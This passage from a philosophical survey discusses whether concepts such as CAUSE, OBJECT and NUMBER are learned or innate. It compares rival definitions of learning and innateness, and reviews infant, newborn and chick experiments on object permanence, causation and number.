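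Samuels's broad sense of learning excludes the pill but is too broad to exclude imagination. Someone who combines ANGRY and AARDVARK while daydreaming acquires a new mental structure through a psychological process. Laurence told the symposium that building a concept in imagination is a way of acquiring it but not of learning it. He seems to be right, since the daydreamer has not found out anything about aardvarks. Margolis and Laurence's requirement that the mechanism build representations from relevant information explains the difference.

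### Plants and single cells

Experiments on organisms without brains test the limits of the widest definitions. In 2014 Monica Gagliano and her colleagues reported an experiment on *Mimosa pudica*, a plant that folds its leaves when disturbed. They repeatedly dropped potted plants a short distance onto a soft surface. The plants gradually stopped folding their leaves, but still folded them when somebody shook the pot, so they were not simply exhausted. Some of them still ignored the drop about a month later. This is learning on De Houwer's definition, but not on Fodor's unless plants have hypotheses. Whether it is learning in Samuels's sense depends on whether plants have any psychological processes, which is already in dispute in the debate about plant learning.

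Claims that plants can learn associations are more doubtful. Gagliano's group reported in 2016 that pea seedlings learned to grow towards the breeze from a fan after it had preceded light. Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants and reported in 2020 that he found no sign of such learning. Scientists have had a similar dispute about single cells. In the 1950s Beatrice Gelber dipped a wire coated with bacteria into a dish of paramecia, single-celled organisms that eat bacteria, and reported that they later gathered around the bare wire. Critics replied that bacteria left in the water could have attracted them. In 2021 Samuel Gershman and colleagues, including Gallistel, argued that scientists had dismissed her work too quickly. These disputes are about what the organisms did, and they don't require an agreed definition of learning, because both sides agree that a real association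 would be interesting.

The choice of definition matters more when a wide one includes things that nobody wants to study as learning. The immune system responds differently to a virus after a first infection, and the change is lasting and useful. Weiskopf excludes this because the immune system is not part of the mind. De Houwer and his colleagues want a definition that researchers in computer science, sociology and genetics can also use, so they apply theirs to systems in general. If a species is such a system, it learns when natural selection adapts it to regular features of its environment. Marcus reports that somebody once told him that the structure of the human hand was learned. On a definition that wide, everything that nativists call unlearned would count as learned, because it evolved.

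### Triggering and the concept CAUSE

Triggering is the case that matters most for abstract concepts. On the textbook definition, a child who acquires TRIANGLE from a few wobbly figures has learned it, because the experience made a lasting change to her mind. On Gallistel's definition she has not, because she did not extract the concept from the figures. Ritchie agrees that she has not, since no rule of generalisation leads from the figures to the concept.

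Margolis and Laurence also contrast triggering with learning, but the three features they find in typical learning do not always distinguish the two. Suppose the first collision a baby sees triggers the concept CAUSE, as natural selection could have arranged. Her mind changes in response to her surroundings, and the mechanism has the function of making this change. What she sees is also related in content to the concept she gets, since a collision is an instance of causing. All three features are present, although the collision only activated a concept that was already there.

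Weiskopf suggests that what a creature learns depends on the particular course of its experience. The child at the zoo would have acquired a different concept from seeing different animals, and the nestling would have learned a different pattern of stars under a different sky. But the baby in this example acquires either CAUSE or no concept. To count her as a learner, one would have to show that she treats collisions as evidence, for example that she needs to see several of them, or that she stops seeing one event as the cause of another when the pattern breaks down.

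If somebody insisted that triggering is a specialised kind of learning that can work with very little information, Ritchie would be willing to restrict his rule condition to domain-general rules. This would exclude triggering, but it would exclude too much else. The indigo bunting's rule applies only to the night sky, so the bird would no longer count as learning where north is. A child who gradually worked out which events cause which, through a mechanism that handles only causal sequences, would not count as learning either, however much evidence she used.

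## Whether the dispute can be stated without a definition of learning

If the first collision a baby sees triggers the concept CAUSE, a nativist will say that she did not learn the concept. An empiricist who uses the textbook definition of learning will say that she did. They agree about what happened to the baby and differ only over whether to call it learning. If the whole dispute between nativists and empiricists were like this, it would only be about the meaning of "learning".

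### An argument that the two sides make no opposing claims

Several critics have come close to this conclusion. Their complaints differ, but we can combine them into one argument.

1. Nativists hold that people have certain concepts, such as CAUSE, without learning them, and empiricists hold that people learn them.
2. Whether somebody learned CAUSE depends on what learning is.
3. Rival accounts of learning give different answers about the same concept, even when they agree on how the person came to have it.
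4. Nativists and empiricists have not agreed on an account of learning.
5. So there is no single claim about CAUSE that one side accepts and the other rejects.

Ritchie reports that in 2006 Mameli and Bateson considered the proposal that "innate" means "not learned". They replied that some scientists identify learning with hypothesis testing, others with conditioning, and others with the pruning of connections between neurons, and that these views often contradict one another. Many features of the brain are learned on one view and unlearned on another. So they asked which version of "not learned" was supposed to replace the everyday idea of innateness.

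Paul Griffiths, a philosopher of biology, objected in 2002 to the word "innate". Scientists use it to mean present at birth, shared by every member of a species, favoured by natural selection, able to develop in any environment, or not learned. A trait often has some of these properties without the others. Beards, for example, are not learned, but they are not present at birth either. Griffiths recommends that scientists drop the word and name the property they mean. A psychologist who follows his advice and writes "not learned" still has to answer Mameli and Bateson's question.

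The linguists Scholz and Pullum, in *Irrational Nativist Exuberance*, make a similar complaint about the debate over language, which they call "too ill-delineated to reach a resolution at all". They blame the many meanings of "innate" and the habit of treating every opponent of nativism as a follower of Locke. They still think the two sides disagree. On their formulation, nativists hold that most of a child's acquisition of language depends on linguistic knowledge or language-specialised mechanisms that she did not learn, and their opponents hold that very little of it does. These claims conflict, though both contain the word "learned".

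### How much the argument proves

A critic might draw a strong or a weak conclusion from this argument. The strong conclusion is that "people learn CAUSE" has no definite meaning, so no experiment could count for or against it. The weak conclusion is that its meaning is clear for most ways of acquiring CAUSE and unclear only for borderline ones, such as triggering.

Disagreement about some cases supports only the weak conclusion. Almost every account would count a baby as learning if she watched many collisions, gradually became surer that one event was making another happen, and would have concluded otherwise had the events gone differently. Hardly any would if she had the concept CAUSE before she first opened her eyes. Experiments can help show which of these descriptions is closer to the truth, however we classify triggering.

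Cain's comparison with knowledge is a good answer to the strong conclusion. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who happens to read the right time from a stopped clock knows what time it is, but historians can still find out whether the Romans knew about America. Cain also argues that the concept of innateness must be sound because so many influential researchers keep using it. This is less convincing, because seventeenth-century experimenters did serious work with an idea of heat that did not distinguish heat from temperature.

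The weak conclusion is still a problem, because many of the most detailed proposals about concepts are borderline cases of learning. Fodor and his critics disagreed about whether a child who collects information about zebras has learned the concept ZEBRA or only a theory about zebras. Psychologists and philosophers have therefore looked for ways to state the dispute that do not depend on the answer.

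### Defining "innate" without mentioning learning

The philosopher André Ariew defines innate traits as those that develop in much the same way whatever the environment, which biologists call canalised traits. Dupre (2021), in *Empiricism, syntax, and ontogeny*, gives the human skeleton as an example and contrasts it with taste in music, which depends heavily on what a person hears. On Ariew's account, CAUSE is innate to the extent that children raised in very different surroundings all acquire it, and we could check this without a theory of learning.

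But people everywhere also come to believe that water is wet, and presumably they learn it by touching water. On Ariew's account the belief seems to be innate. Dupre adds that a trait may develop only in very particular surroundings and still get its structure from inside the organism. On a simpler version, which the philosopher Elliott Sober discussed in 1998, a trait is innate if it is the same in every environment. Scholz and Pullum object that this cannot be what linguists mean when they call the setting of a grammatical switch innate, because the settings vary between languages.

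In 2006, Ron Mallon and Jonathan Weinberg proposed an account of innateness, called closed process invariance, that avoids the problem about water. A process is closed if it can lead to only one outcome or very few, and open if it can lead to many. On their account, a trait is innate to the extent that people develop it in all normal environments by a closed process. The belief that water is wet is not innate in this sense, because the process that produces it could have produced countless other beliefs.

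This account also gives the wrong result in some possible cases. Suppose babies have a mechanism that can produce only the belief that unsupported things fall, and produces it only after a baby has watched enough things fall. All normal babies on Earth would form this belief by a closed process, so the account would count it as innate. Yet each baby would have adopted it because of the evidence, which is what even Fodor requires of learning. Mallon and Weinberg could reply that innateness comes in degrees and that a mechanism that requires evidence has at least two outcomes, belief and no belief. But a trigger also has at least two outcomes, because it can go off or fail to.

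Richard Samuels holds that a psychological trait is innate if no psychological process produced it and the person would acquire it in the normal course of events, a view known as primitivism. The second condition excludes Latin acquired from a pill and psychopathy caused by a brain injury. Muhammad Ali Khalidi offers adolescent depression as a counterexample. It is fairly common in normal development and may be caused by low serotonin rather than anything psychological, but few people would call it innate. Samuels defends the appeal to normality by pointing out that scientists routinely rely on such ideas. Autism researchers, for instance, compare autistic people with people whose brains developed typically. Ritchie observes that this defence does not resolve the case of depression.

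The philosopher John Collins objects that Samuels's account cannot apply outside psychology. People get tattoos by a nonpsychological process, for example, but tattoos are not innate. Dupre thinks it would be better to have one account for both minds and bodies. He proposes that a trait is innate to the extent that we can explain its structure without saying that the organism extracted information from its surroundings.

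Dupre describes two simple systems that respond to strings of letters. One looks for a pattern in the string and reproduces it, so it responds to "ababab" with "ababab". The other repeats the first letter it receives, so it responds to "ababab", or any other string that begins with "a", with "aaaaaa". Both systems need input, but only the pattern-finder's output reflects the whole string. The other system can produce just 26 outputs, one for each letter. If it receives "aaaaaa", its output matches the input, but only by accident.

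Dupre's account fits the triggering of CAUSE well. If one collision is enough, and the concept would be the same whatever the collision looked like, the concept's structure comes from inside the child. But his account still relies on a theory of learning, since Gallistel takes learning to be the extraction of information from experience. In effect, Dupre has adopted one of the rival definitions of learning and defined "innate" as its opposite. He says he is using the word only to mark a distinction, not analysing it, and that such uses do no harm as long as writers explain them.

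The accounts also disagree about triggering. According to Scholz and Pullum, Samuels regards triggered traits as innate, because a trigger sets off a process that psychology cannot explain. Ariew regards them as neither innate nor learned, because they depend on particular cues in the environment. Scholz and Pullum think both are probably right, because linguists use "triggering" for two things. In the first, the information in the trigger is irrelevant to the outcome, as if a temperature above 90°F made children put verbs at the end of a sentence. In the second, a child hears a sentence that is grammatical only if verbs go at the end, and changes the word-order setting for that reason.

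The concept CAUSE raises the same question. A baby who got it from hot weather would be a case of the first kind. A baby who got it from seeing a collision might be a case of either kind, depending on whether the content of what she saw mattered. We can ask whether hot weather would have worked as well without deciding whether the concept is innate.

### Requiring only a few conditions on learning

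Ritchie keeps the short definition of "innate" as "not learned". He replies to Mameli and Bateson that we can use this definition without a complete account of learning. We need only some conditions that all learning must meet, because a process that fails one of them is not learning. His own conditions are that the process must take in something from the environment and generalise from it by some rule.

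He also has to deal with unlearned things that are plainly not innate, such as Latin acquired from a pill. He does this by confining the definition to the debate between nativists and empiricists. In that debate, he argues, only two sources of a mental capacity matter, learning and the acquisition base, which is the stock of unlearned structures from which a person ultimately acquires everything else. A capacity that was not learned must therefore belong to the base. The pill is irrelevant because no theory of child development includes such a pill.

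Learning and the acquisition base are probably not the only two sources of concepts. On Fodor's later theory, locking, children neither learn a concept such as DOORKNOB nor have it from the start. Margolis and Laurence reject this theory, but unlike the pill example, it is a serious proposal about how children acquire concepts. A daydreamer who first thinks of an angry aardvark does not learn the concept ANGRY AARDVARK either, and it was not in her acquisition base, because she built it from two other concepts.

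Ritchie's conditions also help nativists more than empiricists. The conditions can be used to show that a child did not learn something, because learning must meet both, but not to show that the child did learn it, because a process might meet both and still not be learning. But they are enough to defeat the strong conclusion, since they clearly settle some cases whichever full account of learning is right.

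Griffiths has a different complaint about defining "innate" negatively. Calling a trait unlearned rules out one explanation of it without offering another. Ritchie agrees but thinks this is no fault in the definition, which only has to mark a contrast. If nativists say too little about how unlearned structures develop, that is a fault in their theories.

### Asking what the acquisition base contains

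Margolis and Laurence think that philosophers have put too much effort into defining innateness. Nativists and empiricists do not disagree about the imaginary pill that gives whoever takes it knowledge of Latin, so a definition that handles this case correctly does not advance their debate. They disagree about the acquisition base, the psychological structures from which all others are ultimately acquired. Empiricists think it contains a few mechanisms that work for any subject matter, and nativists think it also contains many specialised ones.

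Researchers often state their disagreements without defining learning. Ritchie cites a 2002 paper in which Pullum and Scholz describe two ways a child could in principle acquire a grammar, both of which they call learning. She might use inborn information about language, or she might generalise from what she hears by the methods she uses to learn everything else. In 2011 the linguists Robert Berwick, Paul Pietroski, Beracah Yankama and Chomsky, on the other side of the dispute, denied that their arguments were meant to replace learning with innate principles.

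The fusiform face area is a region on the underside of the brain that responds more to faces than to scenes or other objects. Some psychologists think it is specialised for faces. Others think it handles any category whose members a person has become expert at telling apart, because some studies found similar activity in people with other kinds of visual expertise. Both groups largely agree that people need experience to recognise faces. They disagree about what the region is for, and they can test their views without defining learning.

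An adequate statement of the dispute does need an account of specialisation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article "Innateness and Language" makes clear. The psychologist Michael Tomasello rejects Chomsky's view of language but thinks that children bring many unlearned abilities to learning it, including the abilities to find patterns and to share goals and attention with other people. A definition that separates innate traits from learned ones will therefore not capture his disagreement with Chomsky, which is about whether any unlearned ability is specifically for language.

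### What makes a mechanism specialised

Specialisation is hard to define. Fodor remarked that information about cows is trivially specific to cows, and that this notion of specificity was of no use to anybody. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Making sense of domain specificity*, reply that the useful question is which subject matter, or domain, a mental mechanism deals with.

In their view, a mechanism is domain-specific if it is specialized in at least one of three ways: in what it takes in, how it processes it or what it produces. Chomsky's proposed language faculty is specialized in all three. It takes in words and sentences, selects among a few grammatical options, and produces only grammars, so it is no help with chess or finding the way through a maze. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have proposed a mechanism for detecting cheats that takes in information of almost any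 kind, about money, school places or the right to drive someone's car. It is still domain-specific, because it processes this information in a way suited only to judging whether people are entitled to the benefits they receive.

Whether a mechanism is domain-specific does not depend on the size of its domain. A mechanism for acquiring animal concepts would not become more general if there were more kinds of animal, and one for whole numbers is specialised even though there are infinitely many of them. A domain-general mechanism deals with several subject matters and treats each as distinct, as a single mechanism might for tools, emotions and animals. A mechanism that does only one job can still be domain-general. The rule for inferring Q from "if P then Q" and P is very narrow, but a person can apply it to any subject.

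By this standard a grandmaster's chess skill is domain-specific, and nobody thinks it supports nativism. To decide whether a theory is nativist, we have to trace a skill or concept back through everything the person used to acquire it until we reach structures she did not acquire by any psychological process. Empiricists can accept that adults have specialised systems for chess, or even for faces, as long as those systems developed from domain-general structures.

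Two theories can also rely on equally specialised mechanisms and still differ in how nativist they are. Suppose one psychologist thinks children acquire moral rules with a mechanism specifically for moral rules. Another thinks they use a mechanism for rules of every kind, which at first treats the rule against hitting people just like the rule against talking in a cinema. Each mechanism has one domain, but Margolis and Laurence regard the first theory as more nativist because the domain of its unlearned mechanism is closer to the domain of what the child acquires. They call this closeness "alignment".

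Dupre finds it puzzling that a debate about the origins of the mind should depend on how many mechanisms the mind has. He thinks the number matters because it affects how we explain what children come to know. If children acquire grammar and arithmetic with the same general mechanism, the differences between the two must come from differences in what the children experienced. If they use specialised mechanisms, those mechanisms account for some of the differences. This seems to be a useful addition to Margolis and Laurence's view rather than a rival, since it explains why people on both sides have cared how many mechanisms there are.

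### The positions on a scale

Margolis and Laurence regard nativism and empiricism as the two ends of a continuum. The main contemporary positions fall roughly in the following order, from the most empiricist to the most nativist.

| Position | Unlearned equipment | What people acquire with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prinz | Perceptual systems and general learning mechanisms | Concepts made of stored perceptions |
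| Rational constructivism | General mechanisms for weighing evidence, and some simple starting theories | Better theories, which replace the starting ones |
| Carey | Three core systems, and a few other concepts such as CAUSE | Theories, and new concepts such as those of the whole numbers |
| Spelke | Six core systems | Concepts that combine the contents of different systems, with the help of language |
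| Massive modularity | Many specialised mechanisms, each for a problem that our ancestors faced | Knowledge about the domain of each mechanism |

Rational constructivism is the view of Alison Gopnik, Fei Xu and other psychologists that children revise their beliefs much as scientists do. On this view a child has theories about what causes what, and changes them in response to evidence by something like Bayes' theorem. She also experiments, for instance by pressing a button to test her suspicion that it makes a toy light up. Gopnik considers this a form of empiricism because the learning mechanisms are general. But as Cain points out, Gopnik and her colleagues have not settled what the starting theories contain. Their account of CAUSE is as nativist as Carey's if a baby starts with the idea that one thing can make another happen, and close to Prinz's if the baby works out that idea by general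 methods.

The table somewhat simplifies Prinz's position. His main claim is that all concepts consist of perceptual representations, and Margolis and Laurence note that he is officially neutral about whether any concepts are innate. Someone could accept his main claim and still hold that a great many concepts are unlearned.

Massive modularity, the view of Cosmides, Tooby and several others that the mind consists largely of specialised mechanisms that evolved separately, is at the other end of the scale. Fodor's 1981 position is also extreme, but in a different way. He thought that most of the concepts people express in single words were unlearned, not that people have many specialised learning mechanisms. A single scale does not easily represent this difference.

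Margolis and Laurence say that a theory is more nativist if it posits more specialised structures, a greater variety of them, or structures more closely aligned with what people acquire, but they do not say how to weigh these criteria against one another. If one psychologist posits a single mechanism exactly suited to whole numbers, and another posits five that are loosely related to them, it is unclear whose account of SEVEN is more nativist. Researchers do not need to settle this to find out which mechanisms children have.

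Spelke's core systems also show why it helps to ask about the base rather than about innate concepts. The representations in these systems work largely in isolation, and a baby cannot freely combine them as adults combine concepts, so some philosophers would say that they are not concepts. If nativism about concepts required innate concepts, these philosophers would have to deny that Spelke is a nativist. On Margolis and Laurence's formulation, she is a nativist because the systems are specialised and abstract, whether or not their representations count as concepts.

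### Whether the word "unlearned" brings the problem back

An obvious objection is that the definition of the acquisition base itself mentions learning. In 2024 Margolis and Laurence excluded from the base whatever people learn or acquire by some other psychological process. A critic could therefore ask, as Mameli and Bateson did, which sense of "learned" Margolis and Laurence have in mind.

Margolis and Laurence exclude from the base anything people acquire by a psychological process, whether or not that process is learning. If the base included everything that people do not learn, a narrow definition of learning would make it absurdly large. On Fodor's definition, for example, nobody learns a phone number by repeating it, so the number would belong to the base. Margolis and Laurence's 2013 paper defines the base without using the word "learned".

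This replaces one unclear word with another, since people also disagree about which processes are psychological. Fodor and Samuels think that triggering is not psychological. Dupre thinks that it is, at least in theories of grammar, because a child has to represent the sentences she hears before they can trigger anything. But this disagreement makes little difference to the scale. A theory on which a baby gets CAUSE from her first collision is nativist about CAUSE either way. If triggering is not psychological, the concept is in her acquisition base. If triggering is psychological, the base instead contains a mechanism that turns collisions into the concept CAUSE and does nothing else, so it is as domain-specific as a mechanism can be.

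### OBJECT and NUMBER under different definitions

We can check this with the concept OBJECT, which Carey regards as unlearned. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought infants build it gradually during their first two years by looking, reaching and moving things about. Experiments may decide between them, but the question here is only whether their places on the scale depend on a definition of learning.

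Piaget's infant does not clearly frame hypotheses when she reaches for a toy under a cloth, so she might not have learned OBJECT on Fodor's definition of learning. Piaget's theory would still be nearer the empiricist end, because she acquires the concept through a long psychological process that works for other concepts too. If Carey is wrong in one detail, and seeing something move for the first time triggers OBJECT, then the infant has learned the concept on the textbook definition. But the mechanism produces only OBJECT, so Carey's theory remains about as nativist as before.

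Margolis and Laurence compare several accounts of how children come to have number concepts such as SEVEN. The accounts are listed below from most to least nativist.

| Account | What the unlearned system represents | What the child still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Margolis and Laurence | Exactly one, two and three | Exact numbers above three |
| Stanislas Dehaene | Approximate number | Exact numbers |
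| A single system for space, time and number | Length, duration and approximate number, without telling them apart | That number is different from length and duration, and then exact numbers |
| Tali Leibovich and colleagues | Amounts of every kind, without telling them apart | That number is different from all other amounts, and then exact numbers |

Each of these systems has one domain, so they are equally specialised and their order depends entirely on alignment. By the same measure, Carey's account of SEVEN is less nativist than her account of OBJECT, because it relies on the system for tracking objects rather than one that represents number.

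The account of Leibovich and her colleagues has the same place in the table whether or not the process it describes counts as learning. They hold that a child at first does not distinguish a larger number of sweets from a larger area of sweets. She comes to do so partly because the two do not always go together, and partly because she is trying to understand number words. Some people would call this learning and others would not, especially if she never frames a hypothesis. But everyone can agree that it is a psychological process and that it starts from a system for amounts in general.

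The account at the top of the table also has a stable position. Suppose infants lack TWO at first and seeing a pair of things triggers it. The concept is then learned on the textbook definition, and the unlearned equipment is whatever produces TWO in response to pairs. If that mechanism produces only number concepts, it is specific to number. The account would move far down the table only if the mechanism could also have produced quite different concepts from different experiences. We would have to study the mechanism, not the meaning of "learned", to find out whether it could.

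A harder case is spontaneous activity in the brain before birth, such as the waves that sharpen connections between the eyes and the brain. Suppose similar activity tuned an unborn baby's visual system to treat edges moving together as parts of one object. On Ritchie's conditions this tuning would not be learning, because nothing came from the environment. Since the tuning would not obviously be a psychological process either, the tuned system would belong to the acquisition base and be specialised for objects.

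But a neuroscientist who counts any change that follows a Hebbian rule as learning could reasonably say that the baby's brain learned about objects before birth. The base would then contain this general rule and whatever produced the activity. Unless the activity had a pattern suited to objects, nothing in the base would be specific to objects, and the theory would be closer to the empiricist end. So in this case the place of OBJECT does change with the definition of learning, even if everyone agrees about what happened in the baby's brain.

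### Stating the dispute without the disputed words

In 2011 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for verbal disputes. The people involved stop using the word that may be causing the trouble and see whether they still disagree about anything. If they don't, the dispute was probably about the word. In an example from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them, and his friends argue about whether he goes round the squirrel. Once they have said that he passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but never to its side or behind its back, they have nothing left to argue about.

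Prinz and Carey disagree about the concept CAUSE even if neither uses the words "learned" or "innate". Prinz thinks the concept consists of stored perceptions of pushes, collisions and physical effort, while Carey thinks no collection of perceptions could amount to it. On Prinz's view, a baby who has seen and felt very little should not yet be able to think that one thing made another happen, whereas on Carey's view the baby might.

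The test gives a different result for some other disagreements. Fodor says that a child who collects information about zebras learns a theory and merely acquires the concept ZEBRA, while Margolis and Laurence say that she learns the concept. Without the word "learn", they can all accept that she noticed the stripes, stored the information under a new symbol, and became able to think about zebras. Fodor might still ask whether her experience gives her a reason for having the concept, as it does for her beliefs about zebras. That is a real philosophical question, but answering it would not settle what equipment children start with.

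Chalmers allows that some disputes may be genuine even though we cannot state them without the disputed word, because that word expresses something too basic to put in other terms. "Learning" does not seem to be such a word, since we can talk instead about evidence, memory, what a mechanism takes in, and what it would have produced from other experiences.

The two people who disagreed about the baby and her first collision can restate their positions in these terms. The empiricist wanted to say that the baby learns CAUSE when the collision triggers it. If the empiricist accepts that the mechanism that produced CAUSE could not have produced any other concept from any other experience, she has accepted a mechanism specialised for producing CAUSE, and she is a nativist about that concept, whatever she calls the process. If she thinks the mechanism could have produced many other concepts, she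 disagrees with the nativist about how the baby's mind works, and they can look for evidence.

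## What experiments on infants, animals and blind people show

Raising babies in worlds where things behave differently would be the most direct way to find out which other concepts their unlearned equipment could have produced. Researchers can't do that to children, so they study babies with little experience, animals whose surroundings they control, and people blind from birth.

### The poverty of the stimulus argument

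Most of these studies use the form of argument that Chomsky applied to grammar. For a concept, it goes as follows.

1. Children have the concept by a certain age.
2. By that age, they have had only certain experiences.
3. General-purpose learning would not reliably produce the concept from those experiences.
4. So something more specific, which was already there, helped them to acquire it.

Step 3 is a stronger claim than that the concept goes beyond the evidence, which is also true of ordinary learned concepts. Cowie points out that someone who has eaten a few curries can recognise a new one, and nobody thinks she needs an unlearned mechanism for curry. Margolis and Laurence reply that all learning goes beyond the evidence, and that the question is whether a general-purpose learner would reach the same conclusions as children. For example, some English-speaking children go through a stage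 of asking "What do you think what Cookie Monster eats?" Adults do not say this, and the children add the extra "what" only where some languages they have never heard, such as German, allow an extra question word. It is hard to see why a general-purpose learner would make this particular mistake.

The argument does not show what the "something more specific" is. It could be the concept itself, a mechanism specialised for acquiring it, or a tendency to notice certain things, any of which could belong to the acquisition base.

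The argument also depends on what counts as learning. If every lasting effect of experience is learning, a baby starts to learn as soon as she opens her eyes, and researchers could hardly ever show that a later ability was unlearned. Carey assumes a narrower view, that learning uses evidence from the environment. A typical experiment withholds one kind of evidence, or tests children before they could have had it, so at most it shows that they did not get the concept from that kind of evidence.

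### Hidden objects

Piaget thought that babies have no concept of a lasting object until about nine months, because younger babies do not lift a cloth to get a toy they have seen someone hide under it. But getting the toy requires combining two actions, which a younger baby may be unable to do even if she believes the toy is still there. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (1985), Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman devised a test that required babies only to look.

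Twenty-one babies, on average five months and twelve days old, watched a wooden screen swing up from the floor, through a half circle and back, like a drawbridge, until their looking time had fallen by half. The experimenters then stood a yellow box in the screen's path. In one event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped when it reached the box, and came back down. In the other, the screen swung through the full half circle as though the box had gone, then came back to reveal the box in its old place. For this second event, the experimenters used a one-way mirror to switch the babies' view to an identical screen with no box behind it.

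The babies looked longer at the impossible event. If they had no real preference, a difference that large would occur by chance about four times in 10,000. A baby who forgot the box once it was out of sight should have looked longer at the possible event, because she had not seen the screen stop short before. Another 22 babies saw the same two movements with the box off to one side, out of the screen's path, and had no overall preference.

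This design relies on Piaget's account of learning. Babies who cannot yet search for things cannot have learned OBJECT by searching. But they could have learned it by watching, and Carey admits that even two months "is a lot of time for learning". She replies that different abilities appear together. A two-month-old has seen things disappear behind other things thousands of times, but has probably never seen anyone put a rod into a cylinder. If babies were learning from the statistics of what they see, they should understand the common event long before the rare one. According to Carey, they start to interpret both correctly at about two months.

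Spelke's argument relies on the different ages at which abilities appear. In *Early knowledge of object motion*, Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994) found that six- and ten-month-olds, like four-month-olds in earlier experiments, expected a hidden object to follow a connected path and not to pass through obstacles. But four- and six-month-olds did not seem to expect it to keep moving smoothly in the same direction. Rolling balls show all of these patterns, so a general learner should apparently pick them all up. An empiricist can answer that the evidence for smooth motion is messier, since balls bounce and slow down, and people and pets change direction on their own.

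### What longer looking means

These conclusions assume that babies look longer at the impossible event because it surprises them. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, suspected that babies were only comparing each event with what they had seen before. They described looking time as a sum. Let L be a baby's general level of looking, S the effect of a change in how far the screen swings, B the effect of a change in whether there is a box, and P the effect of impossibility. An effect is added if an event has the feature in question and subtracted if it does not. For the babies of 1985, who had first watched the full swing without a box, this gives:

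Impossible event: L − S + B + P

Possible event: L + S + B − P

The difference between the two is 2(P − S). It is positive if the babies are surprised, which makes P positive. It is also positive if P is zero and the babies prefer the movement they already know, which makes S negative. Babies often prefer something familiar when they have not finished taking it in, so the original result fits both explanations.

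To separate the effect of familiarity or novelty from that of impossibility, Bogartz and colleagues divided 36 babies into three groups, showed each group a different event, and then tested every baby on four events. Looking times depended on what was familiar or new to each group, not on whether the event was possible. In a second experiment with 52 babies, those who had seen the initial event three times were more likely to prefer the familiar movement than those who had seen it seven times.

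This explanation does not fit all the results. If the babies tested in 1985 preferred the full swing because it was familiar, the babies who saw the box off to one side should have preferred it too, since they had taken about as many trials to lose interest. They preferred it only on the first pair of tests, and only if they saw it first. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, tested younger babies and found that the three-and-a-half-month-olds who looked longer at the impossible event were the ones who had lost interest in the first event fastest. These babies should have been the least likely to prefer a familiar event.

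Bogartz (2000), in *Reply to Baillargeon, Aslin, and Munakata*, answered that a baby can meet the criterion for having lost interest before it has finished processing an event. Other researchers had found that eight-month-olds still preferred what was familiar after as many as twenty trials. More recent work raises doubts about how general this preference is. *A stimulus-computable rational model of visual habituation in infants and adults* found that people preferred something new after seeing the old thing many times, but did not prefer the old thing after seeing it only a few times. A large collaboration, *ManyBabies 5*, set out to test when babies shift from preferring the familiar to preferring the new, because so much infant research depends on the answer.

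### Seeing one thing push another

The experiments closest to Hume's question about CAUSE also measure how long infants look. In 1987 Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble showed six-month-olds a film in which one brick slid up to another, which immediately moved off. Other babies saw the same film, except that the second brick paused before it moved. Both groups then watched their film backwards. Reversal changes the direction of movement in both films, but it changes which brick pushes the other only in the first. The babies who had seen the push regained more interest than the others did, which suggests that they had noticed more than where the bricks were and when.

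As an empiricist would expect, later experiments by Leslie Cohen and Geoffrey Amsel suggest that babies become sensitive to pushing at around six months, and that younger ones respond only to details of the movement. In 2013, however, Elena Mascalzoni and colleagues reported that newborns looked longer at one disc launching another than at similar sequences without a launch. If they are right, something in the newborn visual system already favours launches. But a baby could prefer to look at launches without thinking that one thing made another move, and neither finding explains how she could later think that a pill causes sleep.

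### Newborns and number

Researchers test newborns on the assumption that babies need time in the world to learn about it. In 2009, Véronique Izard and colleagues studied number in babies about two days old. They played the babies sequences of either four or twelve syllables, then showed them pictures of four and of twelve shapes while the sounds continued. The babies looked longer at the picture with as many shapes as there were syllables in each sequence. They did the same with six and eighteen, but did not reliably tell four from eight. Four long syllables took as long as twelve short ones, so the babies could not have used the length of the sequences.

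Babies hear sounds in the womb, but they cannot have learned there that twelve sounds go with twelve shapes. These newborns therefore seem to represent something not tied to any one sense, which is a problem for the view that number concepts are built out of sensations. The representation may not be specifically about number, though. In *The association of brightness with number/duration in human newborns*, Bonn, Netskou and colleagues (2019) tested 48 newborns with sequences of sounds that became more or less numerous and longer or shorter. On average, the babies looked longer when the brightness of an object changed along with the sounds.

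One explanation is that newborns have the single system for space, time and number that some psychologists propose, and that this system also covers brightness. Either way, the newborns were far from having the concept SEVEN. They could not reliably distinguish groups when one had twice as many items as the other, and children take about four more years to pass the give-a-number task.

### Animals in controlled surroundings

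Researchers can control what an animal sees from birth or hatching, so they can test accounts of learning that depend on a particular input much more strictly than they could with children. In a classic experiment that Margolis and Laurence describe, Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised squirrels alone, with no solid objects to handle. When he gave them nuts, they tried to bury them, and on a hard floor they moved as if covering a nut with earth. They had not learned this from other squirrels or by practising. But an animal could have this pattern of movement without any concept of burying.

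Experiments on chicks come closer to testing concepts. Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara reported in 1995 that newly hatched chicks that had seen only a partly hidden triangle later preferred a whole triangle to one with a piece missing. In a study published in 2024, Justin Wood and colleagues raised chicks in chambers with video screens for walls. Some of the chicks never saw one object pass in front of another, but they still looked for a hidden object in the right place. Others saw objects vanish in one place and reappear somewhere else, thousands of times. They never saw a hidden object stay put, but they too behaved as if hidden objects stayed where they were.

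This is the strongest evidence here for an unlearned ability to represent objects. The chicks had no experience from which they could have learned that objects persist, and a good deal of experience to the contrary. People are more flexible. In *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, adults and children aged four to six saw a few events on a screen that violated a principle, such as solid things passing through each other. Afterwards they were willing to suspend the violated principle when predicting new events. They may have concluded only that things on this screen behaved oddly.

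Carey treats evidence from animals as indirect, because it proves that evolution can produce a mechanism that represents objects, but not that it did so in humans. Step 3 of the poverty argument is also less certain than it may seem, because our intuitions about what general learning can achieve are not very reliable. In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood raised chicks in a chamber containing a single object, and trained general-purpose neural networks on simulated video of what a chick would see there. Like the chicks, the networks learned to recognise the object from new angles. General learning from very poor surroundings is therefore enough for at least that ability.

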